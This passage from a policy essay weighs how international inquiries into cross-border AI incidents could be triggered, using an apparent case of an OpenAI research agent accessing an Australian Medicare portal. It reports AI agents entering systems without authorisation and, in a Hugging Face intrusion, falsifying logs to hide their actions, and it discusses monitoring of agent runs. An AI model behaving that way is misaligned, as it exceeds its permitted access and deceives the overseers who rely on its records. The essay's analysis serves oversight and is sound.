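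On 26 August OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident, and two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. Neither organisation had a legal right to OpenAI's records, so their work depended on the company's cooperation. The reports came out 41 days after the victim's disclosure, which is fast compared with the biological inquiries. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and no foreign government had to give consent.

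In the Medicare case, Australia set up a task force, and two parliamentary inquiries into AI examined the breach among other matters. The Senate inquiry wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic asking them to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the other inquiry's hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon instead. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California, or to seize records there.

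### What the present rules start

Australia had no rule requiring OpenAI to report the incident to the government. The government is now considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a rule.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

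The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 does. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

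Article 73 sets similar limits of up to 15 days for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, once the rules for these systems apply. An agent doing research inside an AI company would not normally count as high-risk.

The Medicare breach probably would not have triggered a report even if the portal had been European. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The Act also covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and this one was unreleased. Reports under Article 55 go to European authorities, so a victim elsewhere might not hear of the incident even if one were filed.

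The Commission can investigate without waiting for a report. Under Article 91 it can require a company to hand over documents and other information needed to check whether the company is following the Act. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses or gives false information up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, but the Commission decides whether to act on the alert.

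This is a discretionary trigger held by one institution, the Commission. Its authority is unusual because it comes from a company's sales in Europe. If a company in California sells its models in Europe, the Commission can question it without the consent of the United States.

The third arrangement is between governments. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely except that China calls the technology AI and the White House calls it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

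Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident." In talks shortly before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe the mistrust surrounding that proposal, including accusations of AI theft.

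How the channel would work was not much clearer by the end of November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from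 聯合新聞網.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Deadline | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A company learns of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | A report |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission decides to ask | Set in each request | A request that the company must answer |
| US–China channel | Not publicly defined | None announced | A conversation |

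None of them starts an international inquiry, but a conversation can still be worth having. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power grid, an early call saying that it was an accident could prevent retaliation. But China would have only the American government's account to go on, and that account might be based entirely on what the company told it.

### The Medicare case under four designs

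If a treaty on AI incidents had been in force in 2026, with both Australia and the United States as members, the United States would have been the host state, because OpenAI had the records of the agent's run. Australia held the other half of the evidence, the portal's logs, and could examine them without asking anyone.

Australia could reasonably have requested an inquiry at noon on Wednesday 16 September, the day after Services Australia confirmed the weakness. The table applies the deadlines of four existing rules to that request.

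| Design | Model for the timetable | Who could ask | Who could refuse | Decision due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host agreement | International Health Regulations | An international agency, perhaps prompted by Australia | The United States | First reply by noon on 17 September; none for access |
| Green-light vote | Test-ban treaty | Any member | A council in which fewer than 30 of 51 members vote in favour | Noon on 20 September |
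| Independent official | Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any member | The official, and then the United States | Noon on 17 September, "if possible" |
| Red-light vote | Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | A council in which 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | Midnight on 16 September |

Under the first design, an agency would ask the US government to verify the incident. The government could reply within a day by passing on OpenAI's account, then leave an offer of outside experts unanswered. That would probably have produced less than Australia got by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI on 16 September and by the next day had helped arrange a call with the company's security team for 22 September.

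A green-light vote would have gone badly for Australia if many council members relied on American AI companies or feared American tariffs, because those members could have protected themselves by abstaining. In the actual Security Council, the United States could have vetoed an inquiry.

An independent official could have decided within a day and sent a team by noon on 19 September. The official's authority would not include a right of entry, so the team might then have waited for American permission, as the UN team waited five months for Syria's. In the meantime, it could have started with the Australian logs, which would have shown what the agent did on the portal, but not what instructions it had received or where else it had operated.

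The red-light rule is the only one of the four under which an investigation starts almost automatically and with consent given in advance. If inspectors had landed in San Francisco at noon on Friday 18 September, the 108-hour limit for entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention would have expired at midnight on Tuesday the 22nd, the same day as the voluntary call. The inspectors would have been no faster, but they could have asked to see records, whereas the Australian officials could only ask for explanations.

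The decisions in the table fall within four days of one another, but Australia had gone 83 days without knowing of the incident before any of these rules could have taken effect. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell the affected government within 72 hours of recording the incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Faster detection would have saved even more time. OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed it to alert the state government of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. If OpenAI had acted as quickly in June, Australia would have known 81 days sooner.

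For an incident like this one, a duty to detect and report matters more than whether an investigation is started by a vote or by an official. The voting rule would matter more if the company or its government denied everything, which OpenAI did not do.

### Where the comparison with disease holds

An intrusion, like an outbreak, often looks the same whatever its cause. An agent may have strayed from its task, a criminal may have directed it, or a government may have used it to spy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The owner of the damaged system may not know which it is facing. Kwon warned the Australian committee that others could do intentionally what his company's agent had done by accident.

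A treaty that covered only attacks would therefore repeat the defect of the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Australia would have had to accuse OpenAI or the United States of an attack that neither intended. If the treaty covered only accidents, investigators could leave as soon as they suspected a crime. It should instead cover the observable event, as Annex 13 does for air accidents.

The host's conflict of interest is familiar too. The United States would bear most of the burden of a needless inquiry, because one of its leading companies would have to open its records, while much of the harm from a missed incident would fall on other countries. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend.

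Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to secure the system, which is a good reason. But other states that run the same software would want to know about the breach, so a rule that lets only the victim request an inquiry can fail even when the victim is a democracy with nothing to hide about the cause.

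### Where it fails

The biggest difference between biological events and AI incidents is the evidence. Antibodies wane and cleaners disinfect markets, but a log can survive unchanged for years if somebody keeps it. OpenAI could still find the June incident in August because it had the records, and it is reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs the company more than $500,000 a day. The difficulty in an AI inquiry is searching an enormous archive that belongs to the organisation under investigation.

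A company may delete old logs to save money, and an agent may tamper with them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. A treaty would have to require companies to keep copies where their agents cannot change them, and to stop routine deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident. Stopping deletion costs little, so it could be automatic.

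In an AI incident, a private company also controls evidence that investigators need. In the disease cases, governments controlled the hospitals, laboratories and borders, so their consent gave investigators most of the access they needed. An American promise to cooperate would mean little unless American law required OpenAI to hand over its logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both the United States and China would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other, since a government can't share information about an incident it doesn't know about.

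The idea of a host state is less clear for AI incidents than for biological events. A company can train a model in one country, run it on computers in a second, employ the responsible engineers in a third and cause damage in a fourth. A treaty could name the state with legal authority over the company as the host, and require states where the computers are located to preserve records. Without such a rule, each government could claim that another was the host.

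Investigators of an AI incident may not have to travel. Northland's scientists needed samples and patients from inside Southland, but a company can send an exact copy of a log abroad in minutes. This avoids the visas, quarantine and checkpoints that delayed earlier teams. However, the company loses a protection, because it can watch an inspector in its own building but not what a foreign government does with a copy.

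Finally, machines record some of the relevant facts at the time. A server records when a connection arrived and what it requested, and the company's system can record which agent made it. If the two records agree, investigators can be far more certain that the access took place than epidemiologists can be that an outbreak was unnatural, and don't need a score based on political tension or an unusual season. Investigators must still judge why the agent did it and whether the company should have foreseen it.

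### Candidate triggers

Those two sets of records make an automatic trigger more realistic for AI incidents than for disease. Here are four possible triggers, each of which would apply only to incidents that cross a border.

| Trigger | When it would have operated in the Medicare case | False alarms | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's monitor flags an agent's contact with a foreign government system | June, if today's monitoring had existed | Very many | Monitor less |
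| The company's and the victim's records confirm unauthorised access to a foreign government system | Mid-September | Few | Don't tell the victim |
| An AI system causes serious harm, such as closing a hospital | Never | Few, once the cause is known | Deny that AI was the cause |
| A company fails to tell the affected government within 72 hours of first recording an incident | 15 August | Few | Avoid making a record |

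The first trigger is the fastest, but it has the same base rate problem as outbreak detection. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month, and in ten of them the agent enters a foreign government's system without permission. The company's monitor catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other tasks. It will raise about 1,010 alarms a month, and only about 10 of them, or roughly one in 100, will be real, even though the monitor is far more accurate than any test for unnatural outbreaks.

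Now suppose someone checks each alarm against the records of the system the agent contacted, and this confirms all the real cases and one in 1,000 of the false ones. About ten real cases and one false one remain, so a confirmed alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being real. The gain is so large because the two sets of records come from different organisations and are unlikely to contain the same mistake. A second review of outbreak data often lacks that independence.

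These figures are invented. The second step would need organisation, because Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice one email and could not have handled hundreds. A technical office could compare the records automatically, using only times and network addresses, and contact a person only when the records matched.

The second trigger, confirmed unauthorised access, is the strongest of the four reasons to start an inquiry, but it needs a careful definition. An agent that opens non-public files has gained unauthorised access, while one that reads public web pages too quickly has not, even if it annoys the people who run the site. The drafters would also have to decide on borderline cases, such as a page that an official published by mistake.

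Such a trigger may start too many inquiries, even if every incident is real. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. Many are probably not government bodies, but a full international inquiry into every confirmed case would still be impossible to staff. The treaty could let each confirmed case start only a desk review of the two sets of records. A full inquiry would follow if, for example, the agent had reached personal data, the same model had entered systems in three countries, or the records did not match.

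The third candidate is closest to what experts expect the US–China channel to cover. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold was lower, and included an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. A high threshold spares officials minor cases, but it would have excluded the Medicare breach. It would also exclude near misses, which can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. A high threshold is also hard to apply early, because a hospital's computers can fail for many reasons and its staff may not know for weeks that an AI agent was involved.

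The fourth trigger, a missed reporting deadline, deals most directly with concealment. In the example of Southland's plague, a government that reported an outbreak could bring an inquiry on itself, so it had a reason to hide the data. The deadline trigger reverses that incentive, because a company that reports in time avoids this particular inquiry. OpenAI would have faced one because it took 29 days to report the Medicare incident after recording it.

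Companies could respond by delaying when they officially "know" about an incident. Counting the reporting deadline from the first internal record of any kind would help. So would requiring companies to monitor agents in real time, since a company that doesn't monitor its agents has nothing to record. A 72-hour limit would lead to some reports that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI has come to accept this drawback, and Kwon told the committee that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

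As with Southland's outbreak, whether a company reports or hides an incident also depends on how likely it is to be caught. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a company is better off reporting only if it would lose more than ten times as much by being caught as by reporting. If outside auditors raise the chance to 50 percent, it need only lose more than twice as much. Kwon's admission suggests that the chance was low in the Medicare case, yet OpenAI did send the email. Concern for its reputation, or the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, may have been enough to make a prominent company report at that moment. It would be unwise to rely on a smaller company that nobody was watching to do the same.

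### Proposals for an international body

Most published proposals for international oversight of AI focus on preventing dangerous systems and treat investigating incidents as one task among many. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed an organisation, partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, that would certify how well each state regulates AI. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states. The plan has no mechanism for starting an investigation after an incident, but it includes a penalty for staying outside that doesn't depend on the Security Council, and most of the biological routes lack such a penalty.

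A UN advisory body was more cautious in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It considered an international agency for AI but decided not to recommend one at that time, though it thought governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring and verification if the risks became more serious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, went much further in 2025 by publishing a draft treaty that includes challenge inspections. The inspections are mainly meant to find hidden computing facilities, so they resemble a search for a secret weapons plant more than an inquiry into an accident.

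The proposals experts made to VOA in 2026 are smaller and more likely to happen soon. Triolo suggested that dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies run the US–China channel. Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons or infrastructure of similar importance. Both suggestions concern what happens after one government decides to call the other, and neither would let a third country such as Australia ask for anything.

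### Sovereignty

The American government objects to giving an international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States would be the host state for many of the most capable models, so a treaty without it would not cover the most important records.

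This obstacle is serious but not total. The United States accepted challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the incident channel shows that it is willing to discuss accidents with its main rival. Other governments can also use their own laws. Australia could require any company that sells AI services there to preserve its logs, report incidents that affect Australian systems and answer an investigator's questions. The EU already does part of this without American consent.

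A small country has less leverage than the EU because a company loses less by leaving its market. It may also face diplomatic consequences. Policy experts told Khaleej Times that tougher Australian AI laws could add to the strain on relations with Washington, which Australia's ban on social media for teenagers had already tested. Several countries acting together would have more leverage, and they could agree to accept the findings of one investigation so that a company would not face a dozen.

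### Trade secrets and security

AI companies would resist opening their logs because these can reveal how a model works. A record of an agent's run may contain its hidden instructions, its intermediate reasoning and material from customers. With enough of these records, a competitor could train a similar model. American officials who already suspect China of stealing AI technology would not let Chinese inspectors copy them, and China would refuse American inspectors too.

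Managed access, the procedure for protecting secrets in chemical inspections, would probably work better in an AI investigation than in a biological laboratory. The company could show investigators the run in question on its own premises and mask the rest. If it had published a mathematical fingerprint of a log when it first stored it, it could also prove that nobody had altered the file since. The usual problem with masking is that the company would decide what was irrelevant. An independent specialist whom both sides trusted could check the masked parts, but there are few people who understand these systems and have never worked for the companies.

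The security objection is harder to answer, because readers can use a detailed record of an intrusion to repeat it. Services Australia took its portal offline five days after OpenAI's email, and organisations with similar software might have needed longer. If OpenAI had sent the full technical record to a council of 41 governments on the first day, some of them could have used it to repeat the intrusion.

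A treaty can reduce the danger by requiring companies to report an incident before they disclose the method to the international office. The company would immediately tell the affected government everything, but tell the international office only the date, the model, the country and the type of system. The technical record would follow once the victim had repaired the weakness, or after a fixed limit of perhaps 30 days, so that nobody could use repairs to delay it indefinitely. Triolo thought the US–China channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The limited notice would reveal almost nothing about how to attack a system, but it would be enough to start the time limits for an inquiry.
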